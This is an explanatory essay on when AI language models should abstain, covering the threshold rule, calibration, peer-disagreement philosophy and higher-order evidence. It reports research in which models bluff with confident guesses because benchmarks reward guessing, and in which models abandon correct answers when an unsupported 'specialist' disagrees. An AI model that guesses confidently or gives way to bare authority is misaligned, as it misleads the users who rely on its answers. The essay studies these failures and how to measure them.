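# How AI systems should weigh consensus, fringe confidence and unresolved questions when deciding to abstain

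## What it means for a model to abstain, and when a flat answer is worth the risk

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text. People ask these programs all sorts of questions, including some that specialists have not settled. A model abstains when it declines to give a definite answer. Engineers care about abstention mainly as a way to prevent hallucination, the confident production of plausible falsehoods. Philosophers have been interested for much longer in a related problem, which is when a person should hold no opinion at all. A disputed question raises both problems.

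In September 2025 NASA announced that a rock in Mars's Jezero Crater, nicknamed Cheyava Falls, preserves a potential biosignature, a feature that living things may have left behind. Suppose someone asks a model whether the rock once held life. The model could reply in four ways.

- A flat answer: no.
- A best estimate with a credence: probably not, with the chance of life at about 40%. A credence is a degree of confidence from 0 to 1, and a best estimate is the answer or credence best supported by everything the speaker has to go on.
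- A report of expert opinion: of 424 astrobiologists who answered a survey, 15.1% agreed that scientists have probably discovered ancient life in the rock, 44.6% disagreed and 40.3% chose "neutral".
- Abstention: the evidence does not settle the matter, so neither yes nor no.

Vickers, Cowie and colleagues sent the survey to 1,270 astrobiologists about two weeks after the announcement and reported the results in *Surveys of the scientific community on possible detection of extraterrestrial life*. They got the 40% figure by converting each response into a credence (0.05 for "strongly disagree", then 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.95) and averaging, which gave 40.8%. A model that offered this figure as its own estimate would be indirectly reporting expert opinion.

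A flat answer rules out the other responses, but those can be combined. In two sentences, a model can decline to say yes or no, report how the astrobiologists split, and give its own estimate. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, calls this kind of mixed reply partial abstention. It also uses "abstention" more broadly than the definition above, so that merely expressing uncertainty counts.

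Abstaining is an act, whereas suspending judgment is the state of neither believing nor disbelieving something (philosophers disagree about what more it involves). A doctor who is fairly sure of a diagnosis but will not name it before the test results arrive abstains without suspending judgment. A quiz contestant who has no idea but picks an option anyway suspends judgment without abstaining. The difference matters to the Mars figures because, as Vickers and colleagues point out, a "neutral" vote can come from someone with a middling credence or from someone who thinks it imprudent to speculate and politely abstains. Their conversion treats every neutral vote as a credence of 0.5, and those votes contribute about 20 of the 40.8 points. Without them, the average among people who took a side is roughly 35%.

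### What "open" can mean

A model's stated reason for abstaining is often that the question is open, which can mean at least four things. A mathematical question is open when no one has found a proof either way, even if every case computed so far points in one direction. An empirical question may be open because nobody has good evidence, or because experts have a fair amount of evidence but disagree about what it supports. It may also be open because nobody has looked into it, as can happen with the building date of a village chapel.

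Experts can agree strongly on a claim even when the evidence for it is mostly indirect. *Surveys of the scientific community on the existence of extraterrestrial life*, by Vickers, Gardiner and colleagues, asked astrobiologists whether life of at least a basic kind is likely to exist somewhere beyond Earth. Of the 521 who replied, 86.6% agreed and fewer than 2% disagreed. Yet the same article states that we don't know whether such life exists. It uses a scheme from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) that rates agreement and evidence separately, and concludes that near-unanimity based on mostly indirect evidence warrants moderate confidence. An informal panel of four rated the evidence 7 out of 10, while one anonymous reviewer thought it was effectively zero.

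The question about the Mars rock is open in a different sense, since the experts themselves disagree. More discussion may not help much. *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock* (Inyama, 2026) describes a later find and notes that the molecules could come from life or from ordinary chemistry, and that only samples returned to Earth can settle which.

"It's open" is a poor reply unless the speaker explains in what sense the question is open. It may lack a proof, which is compatible with a credence of 0.99. Experts may be divided on it, which is worth reporting. Or nobody may have studied it, in which case there is no expert opinion to report, and the lack of writing about it isn't evidence of disagreement.

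A model learns all of this second-hand, from what people have written. The recorded consensus is what experts agree on according to the texts available to a model, including any agreement that a question is open. It can be wrong, and it goes out of date. The Mars survey closed on 4 October 2025, and a repeat is planned for September 2028. A model that quotes the 15.1% figure in the meantime is reporting opinion from a few weeks after the news broke.

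### The threshold rule

When is a flat answer worth the risk? Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and abstaining earns 0. A speaker with credence p in an answer can expect

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

from giving it. This beats the zero for abstaining when p + pL > L, which is to say when p > L/(1 + L). The rule is an old one. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, traces it to work by Chow in 1970 on when a classifier should reject a case.

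Applied to the Mars rock, and taking the survey average at face value, a flat "no" has a credence of about 0.59.

| Loss for a wrong answer (L) | Credence an answer must exceed | Expected score of a flat "no" on the Mars rock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.63 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.08 |

The same person with the same evidence should say "no" in the first two rows and abstain in the last two. On a yes-or-no question, one answer always has a credence of at least 0.5, so abstaining can be better only when L is greater than 1. When a question has many possible answers, even the best guess may have a low credence. For an obscure person's birthday it may be 0.01, and then even a small penalty makes abstaining the better choice.

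L depends on how much a mistake would harm the person asking, not on the evidence about Mars. Users rarely state a figure, so whoever trains or instructs the model sets one for them, knowingly or not.

The same formula appears in epistemology, where it governs whether to believe something rather than whether to say it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) sets out a result due to Hempel, Easwaran and Dorst. Let R be how good it is to believe a truth and W how bad it is to believe a falsehood. Then believing is better than suspending judgment when one's credence exceeds W/(R + W), which is the same threshold with R = 1 and W = L. Two people with a credence of 0.65 can therefore reasonably differ over whether to believe. If one has R = 2 and W = 3, the threshold is 0.6 and that person believes; if the other has R = 1 and W = 2, it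 is about 0.67 and that person suspends judgment. W need not equal L, which measures how bad it is to tell someone else something wrong, and this is why the cautious doctor makes sense.

### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models set L to 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is a large part of why models bluff. Some errors arise earlier, when a model first learns from text, because a fact that appears only once in the training data gives it no pattern to learn from. Kalai and colleagues prove that such facts set a minimum error rate for a model that fits its training text well. But a model could still say that it does not know. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, points out that a blank answer guarantees a zero, while a wild guess might be right. If two models have the same knowledge,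 but one admits uncertainty and the other always guesses, the guesser scores higher on every such test. Since developers choose data, methods and finished models partly by these scores, they end up selecting for guessing.

The argument has since appeared in *Nature*, in revised form, as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The paper checks ten influential evaluations and finds that only one gave even minimal credit for "I don't know". It also compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini scored higher on accuracy, with 20.6% correct against 16.0% for GPT-5-mini, but it was wrong on 76.8% of the questions. GPT-5-mini was wrong on only 20.8%, because it declined to answer most of the rest. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini never to abstain, its accuracy rose by 5.8 percentage points and its error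 rate by 55.9. That is nearly ten new mistakes for each new correct answer, so never abstaining is worse for anyone who minds a mistake even a ninth as much as they value a correct answer.

If abstaining scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, then a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score. The claim that this scoring leads developers to train models that guess is less certain, because it rests on a plausible account of how developers use test scores and not on an experiment that varied the scoring and trained models under each version. GPT-5-mini shows that a developer can resist the pressure to reward guessing.

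Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question so that a model can weigh it. They tested this on four leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At L = 3 and L = 9, all four scored below zero, worse than a program that always abstains.

Other experiments are even less encouraging. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 and found that models kept answering almost everything, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard specialist questions. When the researchers applied the threshold rule to the models' stated confidence instead of letting the models decide, every model's score on this exam improved, though all ten still did worse than if they had always abstained. *Causal Evidence that Language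 Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers a partial explanation for one model, Qwen 80B. Its confidence did predict when it would abstain, but it gave that confidence about one and a half times the weight of the threshold in its instructions, so it was too cautious at low confidence and too ready to answer at high confidence.

Frequent abstention also doesn't show that a model is applying the rule. Moon tested twelve versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the wording and hardly at all to the stakes. These models are much weaker than the ones Kalai and colleagues tested, so the result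 may not carry over.

### When the speaker can state a number

So far the speaker has had to answer flatly or keep quiet. Allow a stated credence and the problem changes.

The usual way to score a credence is the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the number stated and the truth, counting the truth as 1 if the claim holds and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Saying 0.9 costs 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false. Suppose the claim really has probability p, and the speaker states q. The expected loss is

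p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The second term is zero when q = p, so reporting p honestly minimizes the expected loss, leaving p(1 − p). This is never more than 0.25, the loss from answering 0.5 to any question. At p = 0.9 it is only 0.09. For the Mars rock, at p = 0.408, it is 0.24, slightly better than answering 0.5.

This result depends on calibration, which means that a speaker's stated confidence matches how often they are right at that confidence. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time, and the same holds for every other percentage. A calibrated speaker's average loss on claims stated with confidence p is p(1 − p).

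A number also does better than a flat answer because the speaker does not need to guess L. If the speaker says "about 40%", each hearer can apply their own L. Moon notes that scores like the Brier score are mixtures of threshold scores of the kind in the table above. The Brier score gives every threshold between 0 and 1 equal weight. In effect, it measures how well a stated credence would serve a population of hearers, some of whom would be harmed much more by a mistake than others.

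A calibrated speaker therefore gains nothing by withholding an estimate, so the most serious argument for silence is that the speaker's calibration may be bad or unknown. Wang and colleagues report Brier scores from 0.33 to 0.79 for ten models on Humanity's Last Exam. All are worse than the 0.25 that a model would have earned by stating 50% confidence in every answer. Correcting the confidence scores afterwards helps only to a degree. When Moon fitted a correction on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the resulting threshold rule could do worse than always abstaining. Open questions make this harder because calibration can only be checked against known answers, so a model's calibration on disputed questions has to be inferred from its calibration on settled ones. Evidence for or against that inference concerns the model's reliability rather than the disputed question itself,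 and philosophers call it higher-order evidence.

Listeners can also misread a good estimate. According to the *Nature* article, it may be better to withhold low-confidence answers from users who disregard warnings. Someone who hears "probably not, about 40%" and remembers "no" has in effect received a flat answer, so the threshold rule applies again, with L set by that person's situation. But people misread silence too. A listener who gets no number keeps whatever opinion they already had, and may take the refusal as a sign that the evidence is evenly balanced.

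Finally, the question may be ill-posed, with no definite claim to assign a probability to. One test of social bias describes a Christian and a Muslim running from the scene of a bombing and asks which of them likely planted the bomb. The listed correct answer is that one cannot know. Answering "fifty-fifty" would be a mistake because it assumes that one of the two did it, which nothing in the story supports.

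## Splitting a restaurant bill: how much an equal's disagreement should count

The threshold rule takes a speaker's credence as given, but that credence may need to change when the speaker learns that someone else has looked at the same evidence and reached a different answer. Philosophers have concentrated on disagreement with an epistemic peer, someone about as well informed as oneself and as likely to be right on the question. Their standard example comes from Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007).

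You and four friends have finished dinner. You can all see the total, and you agree to add a 20% tip and split the cost evenly. You work out in your head that each person owes $43, but one of your friends gets $45, and you are both equally confident. The two of you have done this many times. You usually agree, and when you don't, she is right as often as you are. Neither of you is unusually tired or has had more wine than the other. How confident should you now be in $43?

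Christensen thinks you should be about as confident in $45 as in $43. In a later paper, *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, he notes that even philosophers who reject his general position usually accept this verdict. They disagree about why it is right, and their explanations lead to different verdicts in harder cases.

### What a disagreement does to the odds

Suppose a question has only two possible answers, and two judges who work independently are each right 80% of the time. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The chance that the first is right and the second wrong is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and the chance of the reverse is also 0.16. So when they disagree, each has a 0.16/0.32 = 0.5 chance of being right.

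Now suppose the first judge is right 90% of the time and the second still 80%. The probability that only the first is right is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the probability that only the second is right is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. When they disagree, the better judge is therefore right with probability 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69. The better judge should keep the same answer with much less confidence, and the weaker judge should switch to it.

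Agreement between peers should raise their confidence. If two judges are each right with probability 0.8, independently of each other, they are both right with probability 0.64 and both wrong with probability 0.04, so an answer they share is right with probability 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94. Giving a peer's opinion equal weight therefore differs from averaging the two confidence levels. Christensen imagines someone who is 0.92 confident, after allowing for possible slips, and then learns that a peer is 0.91 confident. Averaging would lower the person's confidence slightly, but it should rise, because the peer's opinion is evidence that no slip occurred.

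These changes affect whether to give a flat answer. Under the threshold rule, a flat answer is worth giving when the loss L from a mistake is less than p/(1 − p), the odds that the answer is right.

| Situation | Credence in the first judge's answer | A flat answer is worth it if L is below |
|---|---|---|
| One judge at 0.8, no second opinion | 0.80 | 4 |
| A second judge at 0.8 agrees | 0.94 | 16 |
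| A second judge at 0.8 disagrees | 0.50 | 1 |
| First judge at 0.9, second at 0.8 disagrees | 0.69 | 2.25 |

The restaurant bill has more than two possible answers, so both friends could be wrong. If they are each right 80% of the time and never make the same mistake, they disagree 36% of the time (0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04). When they disagree, each has a 44% chance of being right, and there is an 11% chance that neither is. It is sensible for them to say that the answer is probably $43 or $45 and then check.

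### The case for equal weight

The arithmetic assumes that the judges' past reliability still applies once they have disagreed. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) defends this assumption as the equal weight view. On this view, once you and a friend disagree, your confidence that you are right should equal the probability you would have given, before doing the sum, to being right if the two of you disagreed. For a peer, as Elga uses the word, that probability is one half. If you settled a question years before you met your friend, you can still estimate the probability by setting your reasoning aside and going by what else you know about the two of you.

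You may also take account of the circumstances. If you expected your friend to be the one at fault in 80% of your hot-weather disagreements, then when you disagree in hot weather, you should be 80% confident that she is wrong. But you may not use the disputed calculation. Under a requirement Christensen calls Independence, when you judge how much someone else's opinion about a claim should change yours, you should not rely on the reasoning that led you to your own. Otherwise you could argue that the share is $43, that your friend says $45, and that she must therefore have made a mistake, and an amateur could dismiss any number of experts in the same way.

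Elga's main argument is that ignoring this requirement leads to an absurd conclusion. Suppose you and a friend, whom you regard as an equally good judge, watch a long series of close horse races and disagree about a hundred of them. If you could be 70% confident of being right each time, you could be more than 99.99% confident of being right about most of the hundred. You would then conclude that you are the better judge without finding out who won any of the races.

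Christensen makes the same point with two watches of the same make that have been equally accurate in the past. Yours shows 4:10 and your friend's shows 4:20. You have no reason to trust yours more just because it is on your wrist.

One way to resist moving toward an equal's opinion is to say that the evidence may allow more than one reasonable opinion. Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, describes two people whose credences differ slightly, both within what the evidence allows. If each already accepts that the other is reasonable, why should either move? Christensen replies with two doctors who are choosing between two diagnoses and weigh simplicity against fit with the data a little differently. One is 65% confident in the first diagnosis, and the other is 65% confident in the second. The treatment for one of the diagnoses is excruciating, and it would be strange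 to prescribe it while admitting that the evidence supports a colleague's contrary opinion just as well. Christensen originally tied this reply closely to the idea that any body of evidence has a single best response, but he told 3:16, a magazine of philosophical interviews, that he has completely changed his mind and now regards the two issues as pretty much separate.

Weatherson observes that the equal weight view is itself a philosophical position. Philosophers dispute it, so anyone who accepts it has some reason to hold it less firmly. This problem is separate from the worry that the view would leave people with no opinions on anything contested.

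### The friend who names an absurd sum

Independence looks too strict when the other answer is ridiculous. In a variation by Christensen, your friend announces that each share comes to $450, which is more than the whole bill. You should hardly lose any confidence in your own answer. But your reason for dismissing hers is that $450 can't be right, so she has made a mistake, and that seems to be exactly the kind of reason Independence rules out.

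Christensen replies that you can judge your friend's answer less reliable by comparing your methods, without assuming that yours gave the right result. You have checked that a share can't exceed the total, and you knew before dinner that this sort of check is far less prone to error than mental arithmetic. You also have good reason to think your friend hasn't done this check.

Elga considers a similar case, in which the two answers are $28 and $280, and says the weight of her disagreement depends on the circumstances. Before doing the sum, you would have expected to usually be right when her answer seemed insane to you, so you can favor your own. But if she finds your answer equally insane, and she has been right in half of such past disagreements, you should be equally confident in both answers.

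These replies depend on what counts as a circumstance, which is hard to decide. If the description of the disagreement includes every step of your calculation, then judging who is likelier to be right means redoing the sum, and Independence forbids nothing. Elga's rule is to leave out just enough detail that you can assess the circumstances without going through the disputed reasoning. The rule is clear enough for a restaurant bill, but less clear for a historian who rejects a rival's theory partly because the rival trusts a document the historian thinks is forged.

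### When one of the two is right

Steadfast views let people keep their opinions in at least some disagreements with peers. Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, defends a version that Elga calls the right-reasons view. If the evidence supports $43 and you have read it correctly, you have reasoned well and your friend hasn't, so it seems odd to trust both answers equally.

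But your friend can say the same thing. Christensen points out that you both knew in advance that, in any disagreement, each of you would have a calculation that looked convincing. Finding that you have one is therefore no evidence about which of you made the mistake.

Kelly later gave a strong counterexample to his own earlier position. A mathematician proves a famous conjecture and is rightly almost certain of it. A respected colleague studies the proof and declares it unsound. Other colleagues, each working separately, reach the same verdict, until the entire profession agrees that the proof fails and the conjecture is still open. The proof is in fact sound, but it would be unreasonable for the mathematician to remain almost certain. If the whole profession's verdict matters, the first colleague's must have mattered a little. Otherwise the mathematician could have remained just as certain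 after each new disagreement.

Kelly instead defends the total evidence view, on which a reasonable opinion depends on both the original evidence and what peers concluded from it. Suppose you give a hypothesis a credence of 0.2, your peer gives it 0.8, and your shared evidence supports 0.2. If you split the difference, you both move to 0.5. Kelly finds it implausible that you should move as far as the person who misread the evidence, and thinks you should end up somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5.

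He adds a second case, in which the evidence supports believing a hypothesis to degree 0.3, but one person believes it to degree 0.7 and the other to degree 0.9. If they average their degrees of belief, they both end up at 0.8, and it would be odd to call that reasonable just because they compromised.

Christensen agrees that 0.8 is not reasonable there, and replies that yielding to a peer is only the right response to one piece of evidence, the disagreement, and does not undo earlier mistakes. Christensen also accepts that the person who correctly started at 0.2 may move to 0.5, because they have received misleading evidence and being misled by it is not a failing.

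The hardest case for Kelly's view is the original restaurant. If you did the sum correctly, the total on the bill and the rules of arithmetic entail that the share is $43, and evidence that entails the answer is about as strong as evidence gets. Kelly says that one colleague's dissent cannot easily undermine a genuine proof. The same should be true to some extent of a correct sum, yet almost nobody thinks you should stay much more confident in $43 than in $45. You cannot tell from your own perspective whether your sum is the correct one. Kelly's view therefore works better as a standard for someone who already knows the answer than as advice for the people at the table, for whom equal weight is the better guide.

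His view is more useful when the evidence can be rechecked, since rereading a document or redoing a sum on paper may reveal who made the mistake. He also accepts that as more peers reach their opinions independently, those opinions come to outweigh the original evidence, and the two views then recommend nearly the same thing.

A language model is often an outsider reading about a disagreement between two experts. Christensen considers an outsider whose own assessment of the evidence gives a claim a probability of 0.2, and who then hears from two peers, one at 0.2 and one at 0.8. The outsider should end up below 0.5, because one of the peers confirms the outsider's own assessment. In the two-answer version, the opposing experts cancel out, and an outsider who is right 80% of the time stays 0.8 confident in their own answer. This applies only to a model that has worked on the question itself,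 because one that has merely absorbed what the two experts wrote has no third opinion to add.

### How well justified one was at the start

Lackey (2008), in *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance*, argues that how much a disagreement should move you depends on how confident you were justified in being beforehand and on what you know about your own situation. Lackey (2010) develops the second factor, arguing that you can usually be surer of your own sobriety and attention than of your friend's, and that when your belief is very well justified, this information entitles you to give her view less weight.

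This account is attractive because it covers both dinners. Mental arithmetic justifies only moderate confidence in $43, so you should give way to a peer who says $45. Your belief that a share can't exceed the bill is about as well justified as any you hold, so if your friend says $450, she is most likely confused or joking.

But an equal's disagreement can undermine even well-justified confidence. Christensen describes a lottery with a million tickets, in which each ticket carries three numbers whose sum is the entry. You add up the numbers on your friend's ticket, see that the sum doesn't match the winning number in the newspaper, and are more than 99.9999% confident that she has lost. She adds them up and says she has won. Suppose you each make an adding mistake 1% of the time, and that a mistake is equally likely to produce any entry. Either the ticket won, which had a one in a million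 chance, and you added wrong, or the ticket lost and she added wrong and happened to get the winning number, which also had about a one in a million chance. These explanations are about equally likely, so your confidence that she lost should fall to about 50%.

Lackey could say that the belief was never well justified in the relevant respect, because it rested partly on mental addition. Another of Christensen's cases rules out that reply. Two people can each "see" at a glance whether an eight-digit number is prime, with equal and extraordinary accuracy, but they disagree about one number. Both are highly justified and know that they are sober, yet neither should remain as confident as before.

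These cases suggest that high confidence matters mainly as a sign of a reliable method. If your method almost never fails, someone who disagrees with you probably isn't using it, which gives you a reason to discount their answer without assuming yours is right. You lose that reason once you learn that they used the same method equally well. Elga's version of equal weight already treats this, and most of what Lackey calls personal information, as part of the circumstances of the disagreement.

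### Models and the bare word of a specialist

Christensen's diners know each other's track records, but a language model may learn only that someone disagrees, and perhaps what that person's job is. Tang and Lin (2026) measured what models do in that situation in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*.

Tang and Lin assembled 1,989 yes-or-no questions, each with an excerpt meant to settle it. There were 890 in medicine, 299 in science and 800 in law, and the law questions were about what a contract implies. A model first read each question and its excerpt and answered. Tang and Lin then showed it the same material along with its own answer, in three separate versions. The first version only asked it to reconsider. The second added that another assistant had given the opposite answer, and the third also described that assistant as specialized in the field. The other assistant gave no reasons, so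 the evidence about the question never changed.

Whether revision helps depends on which answers a model reverses. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *h* the share of right answers that the model then reverses, and *b* the share of wrong answers that it reverses. On a yes-or-no question, reversing a wrong answer always corrects it and reversing a right one always spoils it. Accuracy therefore changes by

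(1 − *a*)*b* − *ah*,

which is positive only when *b*/*h* > *a*/(1 − *a*). At 90% initial accuracy the ratio must exceed nine. Out of 1,000 answers, 900 are right and 100 are wrong. A model that reverses a tenth of the right ones makes 90 new mistakes, and it would have to correct 90 of the 100 wrong ones just to break even.

The table gives the results when the dissenter was a specialist. The last four models took a smaller test of 250 questions with somewhat different prompts, so their figures are not directly comparable with those of the first five.

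| Model | Initial accuracy | Right answers reversed | Wrong answers reversed | Ratio | Ratio needed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.0% | 16.9% | 28.2% | 1.7 | 6.7 | −11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 23.3% | 26.1% | 1.1 | 5.8 | −16.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.7% | 10.2% | 22.6% | 2.2 | 8.7 | −6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0% | 15.5% | 62.0% | 4.0 | 4.9 | −2.3 |
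| Mistral 7B | 87.7% | 11.4% | 65.6% | 5.8 | 7.1 | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.2% | 12.6% | 22.2% | 1.8 | 8.3 | −8.8 |
| Grok 4.5 | 90.0% | 7.1% | 16.0% | 2.3 | 9.0 | −4.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89.8% | 4.4% | 13.0% | 2.9 | 8.8 | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2% | 1.4% | 14.8% | 11.0 | 8.3 | +0.4 |

Every model was more likely to reverse its wrong answers than its right ones, so the disagreement prompted some useful reconsideration. Only Claude Opus 4.8 was selective enough to meet the standard. It changed seven of 249 answers, four for the better and three for the worse. This is good evidence that it rarely gives in to disagreement alone, but seven changes are too few to show much about how well it chooses which answers to change.

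Describing the dissenting assistant as "specialized" accounted for only part of the harm. Compared with anonymous dissent, the label raised the share of reversed answers by 6.9 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, about 5 for Llama and Mistral and 2.6 for Claude Sonnet 4, while Gemini 2.0 Flash reversed slightly less often. Its effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 5.2 points for GPT-4o-mini to a gain of 2.4 for Gemini. For Claude Sonnet 4, nearly all the harm came from the disagreement itself. The model abandoned 5.7% of its right answers when only asked to reconsider, 22.0% when an anonymous assistant disagreed and 23.3% when a specialist did.

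People splitting a restaurant bill can also show each other their calculations. Tang and Lin ran a further test in which the anonymous and specialist dissenters gave the same two-sentence argument. Labelling the dissenter a specialist still raised the reversal rate by 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points for three models, and by an average of 2.0 points for the four newer ones. When a specialist argued against GPT-4o-mini, it corrected 70.0% of its mistakes but abandoned 27.7% of its right answers. Because 91.8% of its original answers were right, its overall accuracy fell by 19.7 points.

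### Why this is not a test of equal weight

The equal weight view requires people to yield to peers, and a label alone does not establish that a source is a peer, so these losses are not a case against yielding to peers. Suppose a model has credence *c* in its answer, and an independent source that is right with probability *r* disagrees. By the same arithmetic as before, the model's answer is more likely wrong than right only if *r* is greater than *c*. A model that is 87% confident should switch only for a source that is right more than 87% of the time on such questions. If the source is right exactly 87% of the time, the two answers are equally likely, which gives the model a reason to lower its confidence but not to adopt the opposite answer. The label "specialized in medicine" is weak evidence that a source is that accurate on a question that a careful reader can settle from the excerpt.

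The dissenters were much less accurate than peers. Tang and Lin had them contradict whatever the model said, so they were right only when the model was wrong, which was 13% of the time for GPT-4o-mini. The models had no way to detect this, and even a rational reader who believed the label would have lost accuracy. The size of the losses therefore doesn't carry over to real specialists, who may disagree mostly when they have spotted a mistake, though the break-even rule applies to any dissenter.

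The models also had to answer yes or no. On the equal weight view, a model that meets real peer disagreement should lower its confidence to about 0.5, and the natural response is to abstain or report both answers. Tang and Lin's design does not test whether the models would have done either if allowed.

Models respond to a dissenter's record to some extent, which is what an equal weight theorist would most like to see. When the prompt added that the specialist might be wrong, Claude Sonnet 4's reversal rate fell from 7.8% to 1.4%. When it added instead that the specialist had answered similar questions correctly in the past, the rate rose to 8.8%. All five models in this test moved in the same directions. But the two GPT models reacted more to the title of specialist than to the record. For GPT-5.6-terra, calling an anonymous dissenter a specialist added 6.8 points to the reversal rate, and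 mentioning a good record added only 1.6 more. The description of the record was also vague, since the prompt didn't compare it with the model's own.

Tang and Lin also tried an instruction closer to Kelly's view, telling models to change an answer only if the excerpt itself supported the change. When the dissenter gave no argument, this cut the number of right answers that three models changed to wrong ones from 171 to 76, and the models still corrected about as many wrong answers. When the dissenter gave an argument, the instruction helped much less, and the four newer models showed no clear benefit. The instruction works well against unsupported disagreement, but a plausible, mistaken argument can change how a model reads the evidence.

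### Friends, experts and other models

Tang and Lin's dissenters were all assistants, but Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, varied who was speaking. They gave four models 300 questions from each of three tests, covering reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgment. Before answering, each model read that one, three, five or nine friends, human experts or other language models had all given a particular answer. That answer was right half the time, whoever had supposedly given it, so the labels carried no information about accuracy.

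The models still followed experts far more often than they followed other language models. When nine experts all gave the same wrong answer, the models followed them on 36.5% of the reading questions, compared with 16.0% for nine language models. On the moral questions, the figures were 63.9% and 38.7%. Friends had about the same influence as other language models. In a second experiment, one human and one language model gave opposite answers. The tested models rarely changed their answers, but when they did, they moved towards the human 81% to 95% of the time if the human was an expert, depending on the test, and only 28% to 40% of the time if the human was a friend.

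This may not be too much deference. Bajaj and Tiganj could read the probabilities that one of the models, Llama 3.3 70B, gave to "yes" and "no". On the reading questions, nine mistaken experts shifted the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) by 7.97 towards their answer, which multiplies the odds by nearly 3,000. Nine independent experts would justify that shift if each were right only 71% of the time, because each would multiply the odds by 0.71/0.29, or about 2.4. By the same calculation, the model treated friends as right about 56% of the time and other models about 60%. Those are modest figures for answering a question about a short passage. But the calculation assumes independence, and nothing in the prompt ruled out that the experts had copied one another, in which case all nine would deserve little more weight than one.

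The preference for human experts also depends on how researchers measure it. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports that older models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Llama 3 and Claude 3, rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. But when the models had to bet on one or the other after seeing evidence of how each had performed, they chose the algorithm more often. This preference was weakest for predictions of heart disease, where they chose the algorithm 52.8% of the time and the human 34.6%. They were also more likely to bet on the better performer when it was the algorithm. Track records should determine who counts as a peer, but these models responded differently to the same record depending on whether it belonged to a human or an algorithm.

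## The pilot short of oxygen: what to do with evidence that one's own judgment is unreliable

A friend who gets a different answer gives you reason to doubt your arithmetic, but you can have reason to doubt it even when nobody disagrees with you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* presents the standard example with a pilot called Aisha.

Aisha is flying a small, unpressurized plane and wonders whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She knows that her gauges and maps support one answer or the other to a degree of 0.99. She calculates that she has enough, and the readings do support that conclusion. Then she checks her altitude and realizes that she may have hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs people's reasoning while leaving them feeling clear-headed. Pilots who do this kind of calculation at this altitude get the right answer only half the time.

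The business aviation trade association NBAA (2026) describes a crash in Utah that killed a pilot and three passengers, in which US investigators cited hypoxia as a factor in the poor fuel management.

Aisha's gauges and maps are first-order evidence, since they bear directly on whether she has enough fuel. Her altitude is higher-order evidence, which concerns how well she has judged the gauges and maps. Thin air doesn't change how much fuel is in the tank, and someone on the ground who reached the same conclusion from the same readings would have no reason to doubt it. If Aisha had concluded that she was short of fuel, the altitude would have given her just as much reason to doubt that. Yet she would be reckless to head out over the Pacific as confident as before.

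### How much confidence is left

Suppose Aisha starts out with no idea whether she has enough fuel, and let *r* be the probability that she has read her evidence the right way round. Her credence that she has enough should then be

0.99*r* + 0.01(1 − *r*).

This probability is 0.99 if she is certain of her reasoning, about 0.79 if *r* is 0.8, and 0.5 if *r* is 0.5. By the threshold rule, answering "enough" without qualification was worth the risk before she checked her altitude, as long as a mistake would do less than 99 times as much harm as a right answer would do good. At 0.5, after she has checked, it is worth the risk only if a mistake would do less harm than a right answer would do good, and running out of fuel over an ocean would do far more.

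The final credence of 0.5 depends on the pilot's credence before she did the calculation. If she had known before takeoff that 90% of planes on this route carry enough fuel, a calculation no better than a coin toss would leave her at 0.9. If you learn that your reasoning is worthless, you should return to what you had reason to think beforehand. For a language model, that starting point may be expert opinion. So a model with good evidence that it reasons badly about a disputed question can still report what experts think, if it has a reliable record of their views.

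### Matching confidence to reliability

White (2009) derived a general rule for such cases from the equal weight view of disagreement. Under this Calibration Rule, your confidence in a conclusion you draw from some evidence should equal how reliable you would have expected to be beforehand. Christensen defends a similar approach and adds the Independence requirement from the restaurant case. Without that requirement, Aisha could argue that her readings show she has enough fuel, that this is the answer she reached, and that she must therefore be immune to hypoxia.

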